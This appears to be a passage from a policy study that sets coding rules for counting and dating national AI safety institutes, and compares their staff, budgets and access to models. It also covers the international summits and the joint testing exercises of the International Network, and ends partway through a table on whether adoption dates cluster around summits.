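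Under a test of function, a country counts as an adopter if it has a body that tests or researches advanced AI models for its government. This test comes closest to the reason for studying the institutes, but coders have to decide whether plans count. Documented work is better evidence than plans. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) drew up a list of nine functions from public statements and found that most network members intended to focus on the same seven, including technical research and testing, but several of their institutes were still hiring at the time.

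Deciding whether a body's documented work counts requires a definition. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined what each Network member did in three joint testing exercises, and separated designing a test from running it. The EU's AI Office ran tests that others had designed. Kenya contributed data and, later, test tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. For the codes below, a body passes the function test if it has run tests on advanced models or has funded or produced research on them.

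A country passes the mandate test if its government has publicly decided to give an identifiable body this job. Such decisions usually leave a dated document, and theories of policy diffusion try to explain them, but they do not show whether the body went on to do anything. A mandate should not have to be a law. The UK institute has no legislative basis, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, and CSIS reports that in October 2024 leading AI companies were still asking Congress to authorise the US institute.

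Membership of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes is the easiest test to apply, because the members publish a list. Membership shows that other institutes accept a government as a partner. But the Network's mission statement (2024) covers both institutes and "government mandated offices", so a government can join without an institute. The list also misses later adopters. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, a notice published by the UK institute, AISI, in July 2026, lists the same ten members as in 2024. India is not among them, although it had announced its institute almost 18 months earlier.

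Signing the Seoul statement is even weaker evidence that a country is an adopter. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the eleven signatories praised work to "create or expand" institutions and expressed a "shared ambition" to develop a network. None of them promised to found an institute, so Germany and Italy, which signed without having one, did not break a commitment.

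### Four possible dates

The announcement is usually the closest public sign of the decision to create an institute, and later events cannot have caused that decision. But announcing an institute takes little effort, and ministers choose the day. IAPS observes that the Bletchley and Seoul summits were key occasions for news about institutes. Announcements may therefore cluster around summits even when the decisions behind them do not.

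A country's formal start is best dated to the day a new body opens or an existing one officially receives the task. A strict test of legal founding would give the UK no date and South Korea a date of January 2026, when its AI Basic Act came into force, more than a year after its institute opened. Even the opening day can be unclear as a starting point. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet published on 20 November 2024, a week before South Korea's institute opened, mentions research money that Korea would provide through the institute's programme.

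An institute could be dated from when it got its first staff or director, since it can't work without people. CFG compared the institutes' speed by counting from the date each announced its leader. This method works poorly for institutes that grew out of earlier bodies. CFG's count of 81 days to the UK institute's first progress report starts in June 2023, when the taskforce that preceded the institute got its chair. Singapore's centre had researchers two years before it became an institute.

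The date of an institute's first published output is the hardest to fake, but it partly reflects how open the institute is. Dating South Korea's adoption from its institute's first detailed report, in June 2026, would make it a later adopter than Australia.

The possible start dates for a single body can differ by months, as with the EU's AI Office. CFG says in one place that the office launched on 29 May 2024 and in another that it launched on 24 May. CFG's comparison of delays since each body's announcement implies that the Commission had announced the office in about January.

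### A main rule and the codes it gives

As the main rule, a jurisdiction should count as an adopter if its government has publicly given a continuing, identifiable body the task of testing advanced AI models or researching their risks. Adoption dates from the body's formal start. If that date is unclear, coders use the announcement date and mark the entry.

Two checks should accompany it:

- Count only adopters with documented testing or research on advanced models.
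- Replace the formal start with the announcement date.

In the table, "unclear" means that the public evidence is missing or conflicting, and a dash means that there is no date to enter.

| Jurisdiction | Name at founding | Function | Mandate | Network | Announced | Formal start | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 26 Oct 2023 | 2 Nov 2023 | Adopter |
| US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 Nov 2023 | Early 2024 | Adopter |
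| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Late 2023 | 14 Feb 2024 | Adopter |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 22 May 2024 | 22 May 2024 | Adopter |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | May 2024 | 27 Nov 2024 | Adopter |
| EU | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | About Jan 2024 | Late May 2024 | Adopter |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Apr 2024 | 12 Nov 2024 | Adopter |
| France | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 31 Jan 2025 | 31 Jan 2025 | Adopter |
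| India | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | 30 Jan 2025 | Unclear | Adopter |
| Kenya | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | – | – | Not shown |
| Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 25 Nov 2025 | By July 2026 | Adopter |
| China | No | No | Unclear | No | 11 Feb 2025 | – | No |
| Germany | Planned | No | Planned | Through the EU | – | – | Not yet |
| Italy | No | No | No | Through the EU | – | – | No |

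The number of adopters depends on the test, and on what coders do with the unclear cases:

| Test | Clear cases only | If unclear cases pass |
|---|---|---|
| Name at founding | 8 | 9 |
| Function | 9 | 11 |
| Mandate | 10 | 12 |
| Network membership | 10 | 10 |
| All four | 7 | 8 |
| At least one | 11 | 12 |

Ten countries clearly count as adopters by mandate and ten by membership in the Network, but the two lists differ, which a study reporting only the total would hide. India has a mandate but is not a member of the Network, while Kenya is a member without a clear mandate.

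The choice of adoption date matters as much as the test for who counts as an adopter. Before the Seoul summit opened on 21 May 2024, five of the ten adopters (the UK, the US, Japan, the EU and Canada) had announced their bodies, but only the UK, US and Japanese institutes had formally started. Canada's position is especially sensitive to the date chosen. Its government promised the institute before Seoul but opened it nine days before the Network met in San Francisco that November. Korea announced its plans at Seoul and opened its institute just after the San Francisco meeting. Both countries therefore appear to cluster around San Francisco if dated by opening, whereas dating by announcement places Korea at Seoul and Canada before either meeting.

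### The hard cases

An existing body should count from the day the government adds the relevant task. For Singapore's Digital Trust Centre, that was 22 May 2024. CFG instead gives June 2022 as Singapore's starting date, when the centre opened for more general research. That date would make Singapore the first adopter, more than a year ahead of the UK. Counting from the host's founding would also date US adoption to 1901, when Congress created the agency that became NIST.

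The main rule excludes the British taskforce because it requires a "continuing" body, and ministers had set up the taskforce as a temporary one. Without the word "continuing", Britain's adoption date would move back to the summer of 2023, which would make it easier to argue that the Americans copied the British.

For the EU, coders should look at the safety unit inside the AI Office. The office is a regulator, but the unit does much the same work as the national institutes. If the definition excluded regulators, the body with the strongest legal right to examine models would not count as an adopter. Coders can record regulatory powers in a separate column, which would also let researchers study whether regulators get different access or results.

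Requiring a new legal entity would exclude France's INESIA and Japan's institute. INESIA counts under the main rule because the government gave its member agencies a common task and put two offices in charge. Its date is more debatable, since CSIS reports that Inria and LNE had already announced their evaluation programme in May 2024. That programme was their own partnership, and the government had not publicly decided to make it the national body, so France counts from January 2025 under the main rule. Counting from the earlier programme would place France ahead of Canada and South Korea.

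India's institute qualifies based on its mandate, but it is the weakest case of the ten because much of its known programme is not about frontier models. The check for documented work excludes it, leaving nine adopters.

Sources conflict on whether Kenya has an AI safety institute. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues refer to "Kenya's AI Safety Institute" and credit Kenyan researchers with building new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for a joint exercise in 2025. The researchers also translated test data into Kiswahili, and some co-authored the resulting report. But *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) treats Kenya as the only Network member without a dedicated institute and proposes one for the whole continent.

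Other evidence does not show which office hosts the Kenyan work. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, represented the country at the Network's launch, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. CIPIT's review of Kenyan AI governance, *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, covers the cabinet committee created in June 2026 and a draft policy that would add a steering committee, a council and a secretariat. The review does not mention a safety institute. Kenya should stay off the main list until a document shows which office has the task. A single budget line or ministerial order would be enough.

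For its first year in the Network, Australia was, like Kenya, a member without an institute. CSIS wrote in 2024 that neither government had clearly said whether it would found one. Readers who take membership as proof of an institute can therefore be mistaken. In August 2025, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* listed Australia among the countries with a dedicated institute, three months before the government announced one.

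China's association does not qualify because its members do the testing separately, while the association mostly handles dialogue. The same body should hold the mandate and carry out the task. Otherwise, any country with a good university laboratory and a supportive ministry could qualify. One member, CAICT, is a stronger candidate, since it works under the industry ministry and tests models itself. But no known decision makes CAICT the national body for assessing the risks of advanced models. If Beijing publishes one, China should count as an adopter from that date.

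### Bodies that change or close

Renaming an institute does not change a country's adoption date. Coders should record the old and new names and the date of the change, so that later studies can examine renaming separately. Coders should also record the Network's name change in this way. Its members removed "AI Safety Institutes" from its title in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

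Changes of mandate are harder to classify. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counts two shifts in the UK institute's mandate within 15 months. A body should still count as an adopter as long as its government wants it to test advanced models or research their risks, even if the list of risks gets shorter. The British and American bodies both meet this condition. The renamed American body also hosted the Network's members in San Diego in December 2025, according to NIST.

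If a government moves the task to another agency, coders treat the adoption as continuing under the new host. If it ends the task, they enter an exit date and keep the jurisdiction in the data. Deleting it could remove some of the best evidence of learning, since a government may close an institute because it found the results poor. Coders do not record an exit just because an institute has published nothing, since an open institute can take a long time to publish, as Korea's did. They could review a case after a year without known staff, spending or output, though any such limit is arbitrary.

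### How a bad rule decides the answer

If a study counts the Network's members as the adopters, every adopter takes part in a joint arrangement by definition. Dating adoption from membership is even more misleading. It would mean that all ten governments adopted on 21 November 2024, in San Francisco, which would make coordination look overwhelming even though three of them had working institutes before the Network was announced.

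Under the main rule, nine of the ten adopters belong to the Network, and India is the exception. That is still a strong association, but the rule does not guarantee it. The rule also leaves open whether governments founded institutes in order to join the Network or joined because they already had one.

A definition of adopter can also rely on Network membership less openly. IAPS gives three reasons for including bodies with other names: other analysts group them with the institutes, their own governments sometimes describe them that way, and they act as institutes internationally. For the last reason, it cites its expectation that Singapore's centre and the EU's AI Office would attend the Network's first meeting. This approach is reasonable for a descriptive survey, but it would make a test of coordination circular, because attendance would help define the adoption it is supposed to explain.

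Using the name as the test likewise biases the list toward emulation, because it includes governments that copied the label and omits those that built something similar under another name. All eight adopters would then share the name by definition. Under the main rule, eight of ten adopters share it, and anyone who attributes the spread to imitation has to explain the exceptions, France and the EU. Coders who reapplied the name test each year would also record the British and American renamings as closures, although both bodies kept working.

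A function test so strict that it counts only productive institutes has its own bias, because it removes symbolic adoption from the data and makes every adopting government seem sincere. We therefore use documented work to check the main rule, not as part of it.

### Measuring agreement between two coders

Two coders should fill in the table separately, using the same dated documents and written rules. Founding papers and official decisions should take priority over news reports, which often repeat the Network's membership list. The coders should calculate their agreement before discussing differences. A third person can then settle the disputed entries, and the researchers should publish both the original and final codes.

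The share of matching answers is a poor measure on its own, because two coders who both say "yes" most of the time will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching answers and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each coder says "yes". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

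In an invented example, the first coder follows the main rule and finds ten adopters among the 14 jurisdictions. The second rejects India for lack of work on frontier models but accepts Kenya and China, which the first rejected, for a total of 11. They agree on nine adopters and two non-adopters, so observed agreement (p_o) is 11/14, or 0.79. Chance agreement is (10/14 × 11/14) + (4/14 × 3/14), or 0.62. Kappa is therefore only 0.43, although the coders agreed on almost four-fifths of the jurisdictions.

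Adding 180 countries that both coders immediately reject raises kappa to 0.85, even though the same three disputes remain unresolved. A study should therefore report agreement on the difficult cases separately from agreement on all countries. It should also report agreement for each column, because coders may agree about every name and still disagree about half the mandates.

Kappa does not suit dates because it would treat a disagreement of one day like a disagreement of two years. The coders can instead report how many countries they dated within a month of each other, and list the larger gaps. If one coder dates Singapore from the centre's opening and the other from its designation, their dates differ by almost two years, enough to change whether Singapore counts as the first adopter.

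## Telling a working institute from one in name

A government can meet every criterion for counting as an adopter and still have an institute that does very little. The classic account of how this happens is *Institutionalized Organizations*, a 1977 article by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan. They argued that organisations adopt offices, titles and procedures because others expect a proper organisation to have them. Having them brings legitimacy, and with it money and trust, whether or not the work improves. A university, for instance, keeps certain departments even when few students enrol in them.

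The expected form may suit an organisation's daily work badly or cost too much to run. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations then "decouple" the form from the work, keeping the form for outsiders while the work goes on as before, and that they avoid close inspection because it might reveal the gap.

Symbolic adoption is decoupling by a government, and it leaves the country with an institute in name only. Adoption is substantive when the institute does testing or research that would not have happened without it, and somebody outside the institute can use the results. The first condition is difficult to judge when the government gives the title to existing organisations that were already doing research, as in Singapore and France. An active institute can still be a symbolic adoption if the new title changed nothing.

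Calling an institute "working" or "in name" doesn't describe the government's motive for founding it. A government may sincerely want a working institute but fail to hire anyone, or it may want only the title but appoint a director who goes on to build a good laboratory.

### Signs of work, from the easiest to fake to the hardest

A name costs almost nothing, so it is the weakest evidence, and France and the EU do the work without it.

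Having a director is only slightly better evidence that an institute is working. Ministers can appoint one in a day, and the director may have no staff or, like Murakami in Japan, a second job. A vacancy is also weak evidence that an institute isn't working. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that the US institute hired and fired a director within days in April. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. The institute still evaluated GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in July.

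Budgets are harder to invent because auditors can trace the money. But announced sums often cover several years or several bodies. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the UK institute an additional £120 million, nearly twice its yearly funding, but that sum may have to last for years. It is also hard to tell from a total how much is spent on testing rather than on grants, rent or conferences.

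Technical staff are better evidence of a working institute than money is. People who can test frontier models are scarce, and AI companies pay them more than governments do. But each institute decides for itself who counts as technical. Some staff work part-time, some are on loan from companies, and in France they remain employees of the member agencies. An institute can also have good engineers who spend all their time writing guidance instead of testing models.

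Computing power is expensive and hard to fake, but the usual figures exaggerate how much an institute has. The UK institute advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of national computing resources, which is the value of the machines rather than of the institute's share. It quoted the same sum when it had little more than 30 technical staff, according to a copy of an older description on the grants site GrantForward. An institute needs less computing power to test a model that a company runs on its own machines, as companies did for the early British tests, and far more to test open models, which the testers have to run themselves.

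An institute needs companies' consent to test unreleased models unless the law compels access, so this access is hard to fake but easy to lose. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic might keep new models from the UK institute, and that Anthropic had declined to submit one for the second time in a month. In October, the British AI minister said the institute was working with Google and other developers, and ZDNet Korea reported that British researchers were testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Any record of access should therefore give the company, model and date. A refusal may reflect the company's interests more than the quality of the testers.

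Published tests let outsiders check the methods and sometimes repeat the work. In 2026 the AI Security Institute, as the UK institute is now called, compared the cyber abilities of open and closed models. It found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use this result to estimate how soon dangerous abilities will become freely available.

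But anyone can download the two Chinese models, so an institute that had lost all its early access could still publish studies of them. Judging institutes by what they publish also misses secret work. A finding about biological weapons may be the most valuable thing an institute produces in a year, yet be too dangerous to publish.

The hardest thing for an institute to fake is an effect on a release or a policy, such as a company delaying a model or repairing its safeguards because of a test, or a minister changing a rule. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, citing the annual report of the institute's own ministry. That is good evidence that the institute finds flaws, though it comes from an interested party. It does not establish how many of the flaws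 the companies repaired, or whether they would have found them anyway. Outsiders seldom learn this, because the institute and the company both have reasons to keep the details private.

This order ranks the signs by how hard they are to fake. A study should record means (money, people and computers) separately from results (tests and their effects), and date each entry. If one total covered both, a well-funded institute that does little could score as well as a poorly funded one that does a lot.

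### What the latest figures count

The most widely quoted comparison comes from Korea. In September 2026 a headline in 이데일리 put the number of AI safety evaluation staff at 200 in the UK, 34 in the US and "only 6" in Korea. The numbers come from material that the science ministry and the Korean institute gave to Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party member of the National Assembly. *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026) explains what the numbers cover.

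The British figure of 200 covers the institute's entire staff, including policy and operations. Korea's figure of six covers only the technical evaluators in one office, which also has a seventh member who deals with law and standards. The closest British equivalent is the technical staff of more than 100, which reduces the ratio from 33 to 1 to about 17 to 1. Even that is too high if some of the British technical staff do research and never test a model. The gap with the EU's safety unit, which has just over 40 people, also narrows if only British technical staff are counted.

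Japan's figure of 31 has a similar problem. It probably covers the whole secretariat, since it is close to the total of about 30, including part-timers, that the Japanese institute has reported for itself. Comparing it with Korea's six as if both were counts of testers would therefore be misleading.

The table combines these figures with what is known about the other institutes. "Unclear" marks a gap in the evidence and not a zero.

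| Institute | People | Money | Models before release | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | About 200, over 100 of them technical | £66m a year | By consent; some refusals reported in 2026 | Regular |
| US | 34, with 80 planned | $10m a year | By consent | Stopped by August 2026 |
| Japan | 31, with 60 planned for 2026 | Over 80bn won, for a wider purpose | Unclear | Guides and a testing tool |
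| South Korea | 6 technical evaluators | 8.9bn won in 2026 | Some Korean systems; still seeking wider access | First detailed report in June 2026 |
| EU | Over 40 in the safety unit | €46.5m to start | Legal right since August 2026 | Took part in joint tests |
| Canada | Unclear | About C$10m a year | Unclear | Funded research |
| Singapore | Unclear | S$50m grant to the host from 2022 | Unclear | Joint test with Korea |
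| France | Unclear; staff belong to member agencies | Unclear | Unclear | Work by member agencies |
| India | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear for frontier models |
| Kenya | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Tasks and translations for joint tests |
| Australia | One of four teams tests | About A$7.5m a year | Memorandums with companies | Contributions to joint tests |

Budget figures need as much care as staff figures. ABC News puts the American budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British one. In Lee's material, the British budget is only about five times the American one, at 121.6 billion won against 23.2 billion. Exchange rates can't explain the difference, since both of Lee's figures are in won. One source may include money from outside the yearly allocation, or the two may refer to different years. Either way, the British institute's budget is several times the American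 one's.

The Japanese entry is the hardest to compare with the others. According to 김, a supplementary budget raised Japan's "related" spending above 80 billion won, or nine times the Korean institute's budget. That is a large sum for a secretariat of 31 people, so some of it presumably pays for work elsewhere. Singapore's grant is also hard to compare, because it began before the host became an institute and also funds research on other subjects.

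### Korea's argument over six testers

Lee used the comparison to argue for changing the AI Basic Act. The institute is part of ETRI, the state electronics laboratory, which he thinks makes it hard to recruit specialists and to test without outside influence. He wants the law to make the institute independent, with its own budget and control over hiring.

His office also found that the institute has five servers with graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, and rents two of them from a private cloud company. The office doubts that this is enough to examine the largest models properly, or models without safeguards. The number of servers is more informative than the number of staff, because testers can do little with an open model if they have no hardware to run it on. The limited hardware will become a more serious problem if the institute runs the longer agent tests that its director,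 Kim Myung-joo, wants.

Kim acknowledged to 김 that Britain leads the world in evaluation and said his institute is trying to catch up. In a later interview with 김, he said the institute could not do every kind of safety test itself. Checking whether a model helps people make dangerous chemicals takes different skills from checking whether it is addictive for teenagers, so he wants private specialists to do much of the testing and the institute to help them reach an international standard. If that happens, a count of the institute's own evaluators will understate how much testing Korea can do. For now, private specialists are scarce too. Park Ji-hwan, who runs a company that trains them, complained that Korea has state programmes for AI, chip and security experts but none with a proper curriculum for AI trustworthiness. He has a commercial interest in such a programme, but the shortage he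 describes is consistent with the institute's own.

Kim told ZDNet Korea that if the United States and China could not inspect each other's models, Korea would be ready to evaluate them as a third country. He had also told British officials in August that Korea would take an active part in an international system of joint evaluation. This is a large ambition for a team of six, and to serve as the third country, Korea would need testers whose results both governments trusted.

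A week after Lee's figures appeared, another Democratic Party member, Lee Ju-hee, published a much starker ratio. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports that the science ministry's draft budget for 2027 contains 6.149 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure and 27.4 billion won for safety and trust. That is a ratio of 224 to 1, up from 36 to 1 in 2024. A single project to buy more GPU servers would cost 140 times the whole safety budget.

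This ratio is a poor measure of the institute. The safety money also covers deepfakes, ethics and impact assessments, and the institute's 8.9 billion won for 2026 is less than half of the ministry's safety and trust budget for that year. The safety budget has also grown since 2023, when it was zero. If parliament accepts the draft, it will grow by 36% in 2027, while performance spending will grow by 116%, mostly because chips are so expensive. These rates imply a 2026 ratio of 224 × 1.36 / 2.16, or about 141 to 1. A government could double its institute's budget and still do worse by this measure if it also built a large data centre.

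The ratio is a fair measure of priorities. Korea is spending heavily to develop models that its institute will have to test, and the institute's resources are growing more slowly than its work. But the five servers are a better argument for giving the institute more money than the ratio is.

### A small tester, a silent centre and a new regulator

Korea's institute has few resources but reasonably good results. Its six evaluators have produced a detailed joint report with Singapore, and their tests in Korean are hard to replace. Anyone who judged the institute by staff or budget alone would wrongly dismiss it.

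Kenya's researchers also contributed to the joint tests, but it is not known whether an institute produced that work. Kenya therefore gets credit for results, but its entry for means is left blank.

The US institute, by contrast, has more staff than most of the others, though the Associated Press calls it "tiny", and it has long experience of testing unreleased models. By late September, Congress had been asking for weeks why the institute's reports had stopped. 김 still described the US at that time as a country that publishes its results, citing the July evaluation of GLM-5.2.

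Whatever the reason for the silence, testing may be continuing. Microsoft signed agreements with both the American and British institutes in May 2026 for research on its frontier models, and results may be going to companies and officials in private. But outsiders can no longer tell whether the work is good or whether anyone acts on it. The fairest entry is "a working institute with no visible results since the summer". If that lasts for a year, the burden of proof should move to the government, because Meyer and Rowan would expect an organisation to avoid inspection when its work no longer matches its formal structure.

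The EU's AI Office is hard to score because it has a legal right to examine models but has not yet examined one. That right is stronger than a company's permission because a developer can't withdraw it. The office's requests for information in August 2026 count as using its powers, since companies have to answer them, but only an examination would test whether its 40 or so specialists can cope with the largest developers. Until it carries one out, the office scores high for access and lower for results. The planned Australian regulator should score nothing yet for powers that parliament has not passed.

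The evidence does not prove that any of the ten adopters is purely symbolic. The British, American, Korean, Singaporean and European bodies have all tested advanced models, and Canada has funded research. Japan has produced a lot of work, but more guidance than testing. Australia has working staff and agreements with companies. France and India are harder to judge, and new documents could most easily change the assessment of India.

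### The reply that a young institute is still building

Defenders of an institute with few staff and little output often answer that it is new. Buildings, contracts and security clearances take time, and rushing out weak tests to impress critics would help nobody. The history of the British institute supports them. It grew from just over 30 technical staff to more than 100, so anyone who judged it by its early size would have underestimated it.

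Kim makes a version of this argument for Korea. Looking back on two years, he told 김 that the main achievement was being able to examine risks before a service is in use, whereas Korea had previously dealt with them after an accident. The institute published its first detailed report about 18 months after it opened. Britain took about 17 months from the start of its taskforce to publish its first joint report with the Americans on a newly released model. This comparison makes Korea look better than it should, because the British had already released their testing software by then and had tested the model before it was public. It still suggests that a year and a half without detailed results doesn't prove that an institute exists in name only.

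A government can give this reply indefinitely. It becomes testable only when the institute has stated what it will be able to do and by when. Australian officials did this when they set 30 April 2026 as the date for testing frontier models themselves. In Korea, the shared test facility Kim wants is still only a request to the government.

A young institute that doubles its team in two years may still fall further behind if models become much harder to test in that time. It therefore needs to show growth in the resources it lacks most, which in Korea's case are evaluators and computing power.

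Japan's institute is harder to defend on the grounds that it is new. Two years after opening, it still had about 30 staff and did no in-house evaluation. Korean figures from September 2026 listed 31 staff, with 60 planned by the end of the year and 200 in the long run. That count may be a few months old, and the new funding could change the situation quickly. The slow start will look like preparation if the institute reaches 60 staff and starts publishing its own tests of frontier models, but its youth will no longer explain much if it still has about 30 in 2027.

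## Testing whether summits coordinated the spread

Governments held four large AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, and most of the ten adopters announced or opened an institute around the time of a summit or a meeting of the Network. The summits may have led governments to create institutes, or ministers may have timed their announcements to have news for a summit. Promises made at the meetings and real benefits from joining the Network would be better evidence of coordination than the dates.

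### What governments promised at the summits

In November 2023, twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The declaration includes "developing relevant public sector capability" in a shared agenda but does not mention institutes.

On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments met the heads of leading AI companies to discuss testing: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. According to the chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), the governments planned to invest in public testing capability, "depending on their circumstances". The UK offered to help other countries build theirs.

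The same eleven signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024. In the text published by the Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they supported each other's efforts to create or expand safety institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies". An institute was therefore only one of several ways to take part. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they planned to share test data and best practices through their institutes or other bodies.

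The Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 had a much wider subject, as the title of its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (AI Action Summit, 2025) suggests. Transformer's *Leaked* reported that a draft from 30 January barely mentioned the risks of AI. The UK and the US refused to sign the final text. The Australian government (2025) signed it nine months before announcing its own institute.

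At the Delhi summit in February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations, including the US and China, endorsed a declaration that Fortune (2026) describes as nonbinding. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists the declaration's seven themes, which include wider access to AI resources, economic growth and trusted systems. By then, nine of the ten adopters had a working institute or office, and the tenth, Australia, had announced one.

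Governments made their most specific promises about public testing at the Bletchley and Seoul summits, as a group of eleven. If such promises led governments to set up safety institutes, most of the effect should have come from those two summits.

### How the Network began

At Seoul, the eleven also signed the statement of intent that led to the Network. In a press release that day, the UK government wrote that the agreement had "committed nations to work together" to launch a network. The statement only expressed an ambition to do so, and the version published by the UK government lists joint tests, shared data and incident monitoring as steps governments "may" take.

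US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the Network at the summit. CSIS reports that she and Secretary of State Antony Blinken confirmed the membership in September, adding Kenya and leaving out Germany and Italy.

The first meeting took place in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The hosts had announced those dates in NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024), although CSIS, writing before the meeting, gave 21 and 22 November. NIST's fact sheet of 20 November described the meeting as starting that day, and TIME quoted a speech that Raimondo gave there on Wednesday the 20th. The members dated their mission statement 21 November.

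The International Network of AI Safety Institutes chose four priorities in its mission statement: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The members qualified nearly every plan with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The US became the chair. In a commentary written for the meeting, Adan and colleagues noted that the Network had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions, and called it a gathering of organisations rather than an organisation.

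Governments and foundations also promised more than $11 million around the meeting. Most of it was for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as faked images and voices, rather than for testing frontier models.

### Three joint tests

The US, UK and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot before the San Francisco meeting. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on three public sets of questions. They knew two of the sets were too easy for current models, but they wanted to see whether three governments testing the same model would get the same result.

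The institutes' scores did not match at first. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores on school mathematics problems as 89.9% in Singapore, 94.8% in the UK and 96.4% in the US. The teams compared their code and the model's answers, and traced the differences to limits on answer length and to how their software picked out the final result. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

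The gap was larger in a reading test that included questions with no answer. On a scale that combines two kinds of accuracy, the UK scored the same model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the US at 82.7. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving the instructions it gave the model. The difference of more than nine points between the British and American scores was wider than many of the gaps between different models in the British and American reports of late 2024.

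Singapore and Japan led the next exercise, in February 2025, which tested whether safeguards hold in languages other than English (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran them on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who knew the languages checked the grades.

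Safeguards in the other languages were usually a little weaker than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In Kiswahili, Telugu and some other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway. The results are only indicative, because most came from a single run and few people checked the results in each language. The UK led a separate cyber security part of the exercise.

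In July 2025 the members tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK again led on cyber security. The participants were mainly interested in how to test agents, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) gives less weight to the scores.

Automated grading was a serious problem in the joint tests. Adan and colleagues (2026) report that AI graders and human reviewers disagreed in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader. In most risk categories, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Even in the simpler language test in February, it had reached 18.9% for Japanese.

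### The guidance of July 2026

The Network, by then renamed, met in Seoul in July 2026 alongside a large machine learning conference. AISI reports that members completed their first best-practice guidance in time for the meeting. They wrote it for third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test models for governments or businesses.

*Best Practice* (2026), the guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out the steps of an automated test in order. The evaluator first decides what the test should measure and why, then checks whether an existing set of questions measures it. The evaluator then chooses the prompts and settings, tries to bring out the model's best performance, writes and runs the code, and looks for errors. Evaluators comparing models should always grade the answers in the same way, but they may need different prompts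 to find out what each model can do. They should also check automated grades against human judgement. The pilot and the language test had shown why both precautions matter.

The guidance leaves out red-teaming, AI agents, studies of whether a model helps people carry out a task, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also does not explain how to build new tests or interpret results. Much of the British institute's most important work therefore falls outside the guidance. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) states the same limits and adds that Australia's institute contributed to the text.

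Twenty months after the first meeting, the members had agreed on how to run the simplest kind of test. They plan to turn next to agents, the area with the largest problems in the July 2025 exercise.

### Do the dates cluster?

A simple calculation can test whether institutes started near the summits more often than chance would predict. It leaves out the UK and the US because they were the founders, and it covers the 484 days from 3 November 2023, the day after the Bletchley summit, to 28 February 2025. Seven of the other eight adopters started their institutes in that period, and Australia did so later.

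A window of 14 days on either side of a two-day meeting covers 30 days, so the windows around the Seoul, San Francisco and Paris meetings cover 90 days, or 18.6% of the period. The adoption dates in the table follow the main rule for counting adopters.

| Adopter | Date under the main rule | Distance from the nearest meeting | Inside a window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 14 Feb 2024 | 97 days before Seoul | No |
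| Singapore | 22 May 2024 | During Seoul | Yes |
| EU | 29 May 2024 | 7 days after Seoul | Yes |
| Canada | 12 Nov 2024 | 8 days before San Francisco | Yes |
| South Korea | 27 Nov 2024 | 6 days after San Francisco | Yes |
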